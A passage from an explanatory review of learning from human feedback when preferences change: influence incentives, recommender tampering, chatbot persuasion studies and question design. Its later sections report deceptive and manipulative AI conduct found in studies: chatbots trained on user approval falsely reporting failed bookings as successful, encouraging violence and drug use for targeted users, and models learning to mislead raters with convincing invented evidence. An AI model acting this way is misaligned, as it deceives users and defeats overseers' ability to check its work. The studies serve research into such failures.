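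Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that if an agent uses corrections to update its notes after the first mistake following each preference change, its mistakes from outdated notes grow only with the number of changes, rather than with the number of tasks. Over 1,000 tasks with five preference changes, an agent that receives corrections would make about five such mistakes, while one that doesn't could repeat the same mistake for hundreds of tasks.

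Asking questions before acting prevents a different kind of mistake, in which the agent guesses wrong about something it has never learned. If 200 of the tasks are ambiguous and each question narrows the possibilities to a quarter, one question per task leaves roughly 50 mistakes and two leave about 12. After the change in the household tasks, asking questions as well as accepting corrections made almost no difference to the final success rate. Asking helped mainly earlier, when the agent had no information about its users and would otherwise have had to learn from its mistakes.

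The argument against relying on questions depends on the agent asking only when it is unsure. An agent that occasionally asked about a preference it thought it knew could also discover a change, though some of its questions would be unnecessary.

Another advantage of spoken or written corrections is that they can include the reason. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a user, Kate, likes Coke but wants tea when she is sleepy. If the agent brings Coke and she gives it a thumbs-down, it can't tell whether she no longer likes Coke. If she says that she prefers tea when she's sleepy, it can keep the note about Coke and add one about tea. Later, Kate starts to want coffee when she is sleepy, and the agent should replace the note about tea. An agent that confused these two cases would either forget that she still likes Coke at other times or keep bringing her tea when she now wants coffee.

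The users in all of these tests were simulated, mostly by language models with written profiles of their preferences. They corrected the agent whenever it made a mistake, and their preferences all changed at one known point. A real user might drink a Coke they didn't want and say nothing, and the agent would then count its mistake as a success.

### Judging again after the consequences

If an agent gets a drink wrong, the user can correct it right away, but they may not know whether travel advice was good until they take the trip. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting people's judgements a second time, after they have had a chance to act on a chatbot's answer. They built a browser extension called BITE that asks for ratings straight after a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or job applications. When it later detects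 a related event, such as an email confirming a hotel booking, it asks whether the conversation influenced the user's decision and whether they would now change their ratings.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed these changes to what they had done in the meantime, such as checking other sources or looking at the options again, and not just to the passing of time.

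The statistical evidence is weak. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, but trust was one of six qualities that participants rated. If none of the six had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one result below 0.05. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it.

A traveller who lowers a rating after the trip has usually learned that the hotel the chatbot recommended wasn't good, rather than changed what they want. The new rating should therefore replace the old one for that answer, and there is no reason to give less weight to the traveller's other ratings from the same week. A system that treated the new rating as a change in preference would discard information about preferences that hadn't changed.

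The second rating isn't always the better one either, because luck can make a sensible recommendation turn out badly, as when a pipe bursts, or a careless one turn out well. BITE keeps both ratings without treating either as correct, and doesn't use them to train the chatbot. To train on them, a designer would need ratings from many travellers per hotel so that the effects of luck average out.

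## Systems that change what people want

Most methods that follow a user's changing preferences assume that the learner's actions do not affect those changes. HeartSteps is an exception because it accounts for the effect of its own prompts when it plans. A learner that can influence preferences can gain approval either by getting better at providing what people want or by leading them to want something that is easier to provide.

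Suppose a music service has so much chart pop that pop fans approve of 90% of its choices, while opera fans approve of only 60%. Playing nothing but pop for a month would turn one opera fan into a pop fan, though the listener would approve of only 20% of the songs that month. The listener's average approval over the year, including that month, would be 84% instead of 60%. A learner that maximises approval over the year will therefore play the pop, even if nobody designed it to change anyone's taste.

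If the listener's taste had drifted towards pop for other reasons, the service would also have ended up playing pop to a satisfied listener. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfied preferences alone can't show whether a system respected what people wanted or shaped it.

### A model in which actions change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built influence into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The standard model, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function and a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

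T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a leads to the new situation s′ and the new state of mind θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can be worth 10 to a person today and −10 to the same person next month. The model doesn't determine which θ should judge each action. The designer has to choose.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Showing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. The ordinary Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 0. The converted Bob values being shown them at +100. If each step is a day, showing them every day gives these totals:

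| Length | Judged by Bob's initial preferences | Judged by his preferences on each day | Judged by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 days | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 days | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 30 days | −3,000 | +2,800 | +3,000 |

Leaving Bob alone always scores 0. So a system judged by his initial preferences should never show him conspiracy theories. One judged by his current preferences should do so if it will run for at least three days. One judged by his final preferences should do so even if it will run for only one day, because the score depends on what Bob wants after he has been converted.

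Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems roughly correspond to these choices. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time use current preferences, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF for language models resembles using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising against it over long conversations uses initial preferences.

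A learner judged by people's initial preferences gains nothing by giving them new ones, since the new ones don't count. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measure his preferences, the system will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

Using initial preferences can also encourage change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant judged by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

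### The argument in four steps

The case against simple objectives runs as follows:

1. People's preferences change.
2. A learner's actions can affect how they change.
3. When a person's earlier and later preferences conflict, neither automatically has authority over the other.
4. So any simple rule for judging the learner will either reward some unwanted influence or block some harmless change.

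Few people deny that preferences change, and the kidney study found some evidence that they change within days. But someone could object that Bob's deepest preference, to know the truth, stayed the same, and that he is now wrong about what the truth is. The DR-MDP can't show whether his preferences changed or only his beliefs, because θ combines the two.

The objection matters in practice because a rule against misleading people doesn't require anyone to decide which Bob should count. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbots substantially raised belief in the theory when told to argue for it and substantially lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling the chatbots to give only accurate information greatly weakened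 their ability to promote the theories. But such a rule wouldn't protect Derek, because an assistant could push him into poetry using only true remarks about his talent.

### Does a shorter horizon remove the incentive?

A learner's ability to affect people's preferences might be harmless if the learner never planned far enough ahead to benefit from using it. In the table, a system judged by Bob's current preferences does not influence him if it plans for only one day.

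Carroll and colleagues prove that long planning is dangerous in a simplified setting where one action permanently switches a person from one reward function to another. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a learner judged by current preferences will cause the switch whenever it plans far enough ahead. The music service meets this condition because 90% is more than 60%. Over a long enough period, the gains in later months outweigh the bad first month, which happens only once.

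But planning over a shorter period can also encourage a system to influence users. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so only a learner that plans far enough ahead to account for that loss has a reason to avoid it. A short horizon also makes a system less useful. A language tutor that maximised approval over the next minute would never set a difficult exercise.

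### Should an earlier or a later preference count?

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Months later, she orders fast food every day and is happy with the assistant, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request. If a system is always judged by people's later preferences, any influence that makes people approve of the result will count as justified.

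Therapy and education are valuable partly because they change what people want. A system that is always judged by people's earlier preferences would work against this kind of change. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot judged by his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

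Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in what people want, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. This is more sensible than always favouring earlier or later preferences, but it requires knowing why a person's preferences changed. In the kidney study, people's choices alone didn't show why.

One proposal, reflective endorsement, counts the preferences a person would have if they knew the facts and had thought them over. It gives a plausible answer in Bob's case, since he would probably reject conspiracy theories once he understood the evidence. But someone has to work out what he would conclude, and a system that chooses which facts he sees first can affect the result. Maximising the endorsed preferences can also lead a person away from them, as maximising Derek's ambition did.

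Reflective endorsement may work better as a warning sign than as a target. If people learn how a system has changed them and object, that is good evidence of unwanted influence. Their approval is weaker evidence, because the same influence could have led them to approve.

Consent is another way to decide which changes a system may pursue. Someone who signs up with a tutor agrees in advance to a particular kind of change, and the tutor can pursue it without keeping the student's other preferences fixed. But consent given after the influence has begun may be a result of that influence, and consent to vague "personalisation" could cover almost anything.

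If Alice can't withdraw her original instruction, she stays bound by it even if she changes her mind. If she can, a system rewarded for her satisfaction has an incentive to persuade her to withdraw it. The DR-MDP can't directly express her wishes about how her preferences change, because its reward functions are defined over situations and actions, not over changes from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to include such meta-preferences.

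### Comparing with a world without the system

A designer could avoid choosing between the earlier and the later person by asking how the preferences would have developed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with recommenders. They approximated the absence of a recommender by one that shows items at random, and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They then penalised a recommender according to

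D = Σ (value of the chosen item to the actual user − its value to the user under natural shifts),

where the sum runs over all time steps. Suppose someone watches a video that is worth 9 to them now but would have been worth only 4 if they had never used the recommender. That video adds 5 to the penalty.

This measure flags changes for investigation but does not show that they are bad. For example, the penalty also rises when someone discovers chess through a recommender and comes to love it. The baseline is debatable too, because a stream of random videos is quite different from having no recommender.

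Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that allows some influence. It accepts a policy only if the person, under every set of preferences they could come to have, would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one for which no alternative would be rated higher under one set of preferences without being rated lower under another. A tutor passes if both the beginner and the expert the beginner could become would rate the lessons at least as highly as no lessons. The system that converts Bob fails, because the ordinary Bob would rather it did nothing. But an objection under any one set of preferences is enough to reject a policy, so the rule would block a programme that helps people to stop smoking if, under just one of those sets, the person valued smoking above all else.

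Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either rewarded undesirable influence in some example or could be too cautious to be useful. This supports the conclusion of the four-step argument but doesn't fully establish it, because the examples prove only that none of these objectives is reliable in every setting. A better objective might still exist, and failures might be rare in practice. Carroll and colleagues also note that people often manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences should count.

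### Recommenders with simulated users

Simulations have confirmed that learning algorithms will influence users when doing so increases reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), the standard Q-learning algorithm learned to recommend media in ways that shifted simulated users' preferences.

The 2022 study of natural preference shifts also used simulated users. A long-term recommender, trained with reinforcement learning, pushed their preferences towards a single spot on a scale. A short-term recommender, which considered only the next step, did the same less strongly. Without either, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. By the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-term one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for departing from natural shifts. The penalised recommender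 still kept users engaged.

The researchers also trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users. Its predictions were almost as accurate as those made with the true rules. A company could use such a model to check for unwanted influence before releasing a new recommender.

In both studies, the designers decided how easily the simulated users' preferences would change. The results show what a learner will do if people can be influenced in this way, but not how easily real people can be influenced.

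### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for the same incentive in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, played by other language models.
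2. The simulated users' reactions determined which conversations got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
3. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones.

Some simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted to hear that these were fine.

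When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and behave properly with everyone else. It identified these users from cues in the background information it had about each person. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this chatbot scored the same as before training.

Safeguards only partly helped. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

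These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so they provide little evidence about lasting changes in what people want. The chatbot found people who were already easy to please rather than making more people so. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which they attribute to unstable training. For long-term influence, the targeting matters most, because if a system influences only 2% of its users, the average change across all users could be close to zero even if those users change a great deal.

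### How far chatbots move real people

Most of the evidence from real people comes from chatbots that researchers told to persuade, rather than from chatbots trained to maximise approval over months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared such chatbots with professional canvassers and championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The chatbots were reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers.

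In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this ability has not shown up outside such studies. A week later, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment that helps explain why. They built a chatbot with features like those of commercial ones, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

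| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Change on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, although the more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect.

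Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Adjusting for exposure only doubled the effect, to 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. The covert mentions were also short, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

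The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In another part of the study, people discussed social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

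Users exposed to covert persuasion were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Training on approval should therefore discourage this kind of influence, but it would favour influence that people enjoy, which this experiment didn't test. Costello and colleagues found a hint of this danger when people rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked them.

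### How long the effects last

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various actions were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of actions that a person had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of those rated above 5. Among the 26 people with low initial ratings, the average for these actions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. Among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, the average for actions initially rated above 5 fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8.

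Some of this change may not be due to persuasion. People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one next time, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Ratings of actions that people discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed, but those ratings had started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been a stronger test.

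Whether AI can influence someone's views may depend on the direction of the change. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to increase their confidence had no detectable effect. If that holds more widely, a chatbot that constantly agrees with its users might please them without making their political views firmer. Influence can also be reversible. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections undid the effect of the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories.

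### Coming to prefer the system itself

A system can also gain approval if people come to prefer it to the alternatives. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger.

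The gap between the two groups seems to have come mostly from people who talked to a human and liked the idea more afterwards, rather than from people coming to prefer an AI after talking to one. Among those assigned to a stranger, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had already said they would prefer one, and the conversation barely changed that share.

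A longer trial, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, is more relevant to influence. It studied 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People's preferences about whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Nobody had told the chatbot to cause this shift. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise use over many months could end up rewarding the shift, because people who prefer talking to the chatbot will probably use it more.

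Some of these people may have been learning about AI rather than changing what they wanted. In the five-minute experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected. If the same happened over the 28 days, these people were like the listener who tries a new genre and finds they enjoy it, and a strict rule against influence would have prevented that discovery.

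## Questions that people can answer well

A teacher who is rested and willing, and whose preferences haven't changed, can still give a useless answer if the question is too hard. Someone comparing two ten-minute videos may forget how the first began by the time the second ends. Someone with three minutes to check a summary of a long report doesn't have time to read the report. A rater who doesn't program has to judge code by how tidy it looks, and a beginner at chess can't foresee that a harmless-looking move will lose the game twenty moves later. In each case, a designer can change the question to suit the person's limits.

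### What an answer is worth

Suppose a household robot needs to learn how fast, from 0 to 10 metres per second, its user wants it to move when it fetches plates. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half of the possible speeds if the user always answered correctly, but a real user can't see the difference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Asking Easy Questions* to argue that a robot should consider how well the person can answer as well as how much it would learn from a correct answer.

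They do this with information gain, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person's reward function. It equals

the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about the answer.

The first term is large when the robot can't predict what this user will say. The second is large when even someone who knew the user's reward function exactly couldn't predict it, because the user finds the options nearly equal. If the user picks one of two options with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

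H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the user's ideal speed being 2 or 8 metres per second. Each metre per second away from the ideal reduces the reward by one unit, and the user follows the Boltzmann model with b = 1. The robot's uncertainty about the user's answer is then 1 bit for every question in the table.

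| Question | Chance of picking the slower speed if the ideal is 2 | Same chance if the ideal is 8 | User's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1? | 55% | 45% | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 3.9 or 6.1? | 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 2 or 8? | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.02 bits | 0.98 bits |

An ideal answerer would provide one full bit of information in each row. The robot would need more than 70 of this user's answers to the first question to learn as much as it does from one answer to the second.

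### Easy questions

Many earlier systems chose questions by volume removal. The robot gives each possible reward function a weight, and each answer reduces the weight of the functions under which that answer was unlikely. The robot asks the question that it expects to remove the most weight. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the person two copies of the same clip is an optimal question under this rule. Each answer then has a probability of 50% under every reward function, so all the weights halve, and no two-option question can remove more. But the robot learns nothing because the weights stay in the same proportions, and the same question scores zero under information gain. Volume removal works in practice only because the computer's search usually stops at some other question.

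Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments. Fifteen people took part in two simulations, a car in traffic and a robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people watched a real robot arm reach past obstacles. In each experiment, people answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method each came from. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three. In both simulations, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart in these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to them. The participants had ranked the task's features beforehand to help them answer consistently, so the average user may be less reliable.

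In simulations without people, adding an "about equal" button reduced wrong answers. The model behind the button assumes there is a smallest difference, δ, that a person can notice. With δ = 1, the user in the example would press the button 46% of the time when asked to compare 4.9 and 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that information gain depends on an accurate model of the person. A robot that overestimates someone's eyesight or expertise will keep asking questions that it wrongly judges to be informative.

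Newer methods choose clips by more visible criteria. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that people have nothing to judge when a robot arm barely moves. The system draws pairs of clips at random, keeps those with the most movement, and then picks the pairs in which the arm's directions of movement differ most. Adding SENIOR raised average success on six simulated tasks from 54% to 97% with one existing method and from 53% to 86% with another.

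SENIOR also rewards the robot for exploring states that resemble preferred ones, so the choice of clips explains only part of the gain. The simulated teacher always picked the clip with the higher true reward, however similar the two looked. No comparison is hard for such a teacher, so these results can't show that people would make fewer mistakes.

A designer can also improve the clips themselves. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), the learner starts with a rough reward function, such as an engineer's best guess, and uses people's comparisons to learn a correction to add to it. Early clips therefore show the robot attempting the task instead of moving aimlessly, which Cao and colleagues expect to make them easier to judge. Learning was faster in their main experiments, but these also used a simulated teacher.

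### Partial return and regret

Even an easy question can mislead a learner that misunderstands what the answer means. When people watch two short clips and pick one, what are they comparing? Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that it is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Another possibility is regret, the amount by which the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

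(best total still possible at the start) − (reward earned in the clip + best total still possible at the end).

Suppose a delivery van is ten moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, arriving adds 50, and each coin along the way adds 1 and can be collected once. The best possible total is 40. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin on each. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing.

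| | Partial return | Best total after the clip, including the clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (coins) | 0 | 37 | 3 |
| Clip B (towards the destination) | −3 | 40 | 0 |

With b = 1, people who judge by partial return will pick A 95% of the time, while those who judge by regret will pick B just as often. A learner that assumes the wrong criterion will draw the wrong conclusion from an honest and careful answer.

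Regret is the negative of an advantage measured against the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour, so its standard doesn't rise as the learner improves. To assess regret, the viewer has to judge what could still happen after the clip ends. The two accounts agree for a chatbot that gives a single answer, since nothing comes after the clip, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

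### Showing, training and rewording

Designers usually try to find the model that fits people best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model. They taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game much like the one above, then asked them to compare clips of up to three moves. They tried three ways of steering people towards partial return or regret:

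- Some people saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, with no instruction to use it. This was a test of principle, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already have the reward function.
- Others practised calculating one of the two quantities and got feedback on 12 practice comparisons. They then answered a matching question, such as which path had the highest "score so far".
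- A third set had no special training and saw only a reworded question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

In another version of the training experiment, people learned the method in the delivery game and then judged clips from an unfamiliar game about a spaceship. The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended model ranked higher. The first figure in each cell is for a control group, and the second is for the group that the researchers tried to steer.

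| Method | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In every control group, regret matched people's choices better than partial return did. So people already lean towards regret, which most algorithms don't use, and it was easier to move them towards partial return because they had more room to shift that way.

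Rewording the question required no extra resources and had a small but statistically significant effect for partial return, but none for regret. Rewording can also shift people's answers in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up. By one measure, it instead moved them significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision rather than the luck that followed.

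These results come from small groups of people who understood the game well. The training and rewording experiments had nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests treated each of their hundreds of answers as a separate observation, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment because those people failed checks of understanding or attention. In the first training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret.

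### Consistent answers and a wrong reward function

People trained on partial return gave answers that fitted the model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers often produced poor driving, probably because most pairs showed two clips of exactly three moves each. If the learner mistakenly adds 2 to the reward for every move, both clips' totals rise by 6 and the comparison doesn't change, so the answers can't rule out this error. But a move that should have a reward of −1 now has a reward of +1, and the van gets the most reward by driving around forever.

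Comparisons where one clip reaches the destination early can expose the error, because the shorter clip gains less from the extra reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 such pairs, with computer-generated answers, learning from partial return improved. A set of questions can therefore be easy to answer, and all the answers correct, but still lack information the learner needs.

### The suspected role of mental load

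Training people to use regret failed when they had to apply it in a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the work was too demanding. To calculate regret, people had to add up a clip's score, which is all that partial return requires, and then find the best route from where the clip ended. They had also just learned a second set of rules.

The participants' reports support this. People trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than people trained on partial return, with average ratings of 2.4 and 1.2 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also rated their ability to work out regret at 4.6 out of 7, while the other group rated their ability to work out partial return at 6.0. But the regret group agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 compared with 4.8), so reluctance doesn't explain the failure.

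The evidence is thin. A score of 2.4 is close to the easy end of the scale, and the control group already matched regret 73% of the time. Nobody varied the load on its own, for example by giving some people a day's rest between the two games. If rest restored the effect, fatigue would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the calculation may be too hard, and it might be better to ask people for a quick impression of which clip shows better driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave that approach to future work.

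### Does this fit the person to the algorithm?

One could object that this approach teaches people to answer in a way that suits the machine, when RLHF is supposed to adapt machines to people. A rater who has learned to count only the score so far may ignore a danger just beyond the end of the clip, even though it matters to them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. Similarly, a doctor who asks a patient to rate pain from 0 to 10 teaches the patient a convention without changing the pain. There is also no neutral way to ask. When asked "Which path do you prefer?", each rater has to decide what the question means, but the algorithm interprets all the answers in the same way.

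The reply is convincing as long as the convention can express what people care about. The experiments can't test that, because the researchers gave everyone the reward function and told them to maximise the score, so participants had no wishes of their own that the training could have suppressed or changed. In the first training experiment, people taught to use partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those taught to use regret, which may mean that the partial return rule left something out. A designer could check for such gaps by showing raters the behaviour that results from their answers and asking, in ordinary words, whether they like it, much as Bıyık and colleagues did at the end of their simulations.

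### Ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations

A designer can also ask for a different kind of feedback instead of adjusting the question. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a tension between expressive feedback, which helps people convey what they know and want, and feedback that a learner can turn into an update. For example, a spoken complaint can convey much more than a click on the better of two clips, but it is harder for the learner to use.

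The table gives the most information that each kind of feedback could carry, assuming a robot that can move in four directions.

| Feedback | What the person has to do | Upper limit | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Judge one behaviour against a remembered standard | 3.3 bits | The standard shifts |
| Comparison of two clips | Keep both in mind and choose | 1 bit | Gives no reason and no degree |
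| Correction of one move | Notice the mistake in time and know a better move | 2 bits, plus its timing | Needs constant attention, and often special equipment |
| Demonstration of ten moves | Perform the task | 20 bits | Limited by the person's own skill |

Real feedback carries less information. If a demonstrator's moves are mostly predictable, the learner gains little new information from them, and if the demonstrator is clumsy, some of the moves are misleading. The information gained per minute also depends on how quickly people can answer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison, so a minute of comparisons could in principle provide 12 to 20 bits, about as much as the demonstration. Ranking also gets more information from the same reading. Putting nine chatbot answers in order can yield up to 18.5 bits, though the rater has to remember all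 nine.

The best kind of feedback depends on what limits the teacher. Comparisons suit people who can recognise good work but can't produce it. Demonstrations suit experts with little time to watch a learner fail. Corrections suit tasks where mistakes are obvious at once, but they help little if the harm appears an hour later. If the teacher can't foresee consequences, none of these is enough unless the designer shows them what happened next.

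### When explanations help

A learner can also make a question easier to answer by explaining what it did or what it believes. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* recommends different explanations at different stages. Engineers building a system may want long, detailed ones. People using the finished system need fast, clear and brief ones, because a badly timed explanation can make them worse at the task. The survey suggests measuring an explanation's burden by its length and by how much its parts repeat one another.

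An explanation is most likely to help if it replaces work that people would otherwise have to do, and to add load if they must first learn how to read it. The delivery game provides an example of each. Displaying a clip's partial return or regret meant people didn't have to calculate it, and their choices matched the corresponding model 20 to 27 percentage points more often, even though nobody told them to use the display. Teaching people to work out regret for themselves gave them more to do, and in the new game the lesson had no measurable effect on their choices.

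Questions can also serve as explanations. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot chose multiple-choice questions that gathered information and showed the user what it had learned so far. It still learned as quickly as the best existing methods. Such questions might also help chatbot users tell whether the system has improved.

Training a learner on approval rewards it for giving explanations that people approve of, whether or not they are accurate.

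### Outputs that raters can't check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in two tasks. In the first, a small language model answered a two-choice question about a text and argued for its answer. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

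The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning on simulated human approval. For the first task, they tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and one based on general chatbot preferences. For the second, raters in a pilot wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. Other people had already carefully established the correct answers.

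| Task | Raters' errors before training | Raters' errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of arguments | 43% | 59% | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 41% | 48% | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 31% | 46% | 30% | 48% |

Raters approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, the raters' judgments after training were less accurate than a coin toss. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they weren't being lazy.

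The models' mistakes were harder to detect after training. Before training, their arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or cited invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was convincing. Faulty programs also became harder to read and passed every test the raters thought of, whereas those written before training had usually failed the first test.

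### A dispute about the cause

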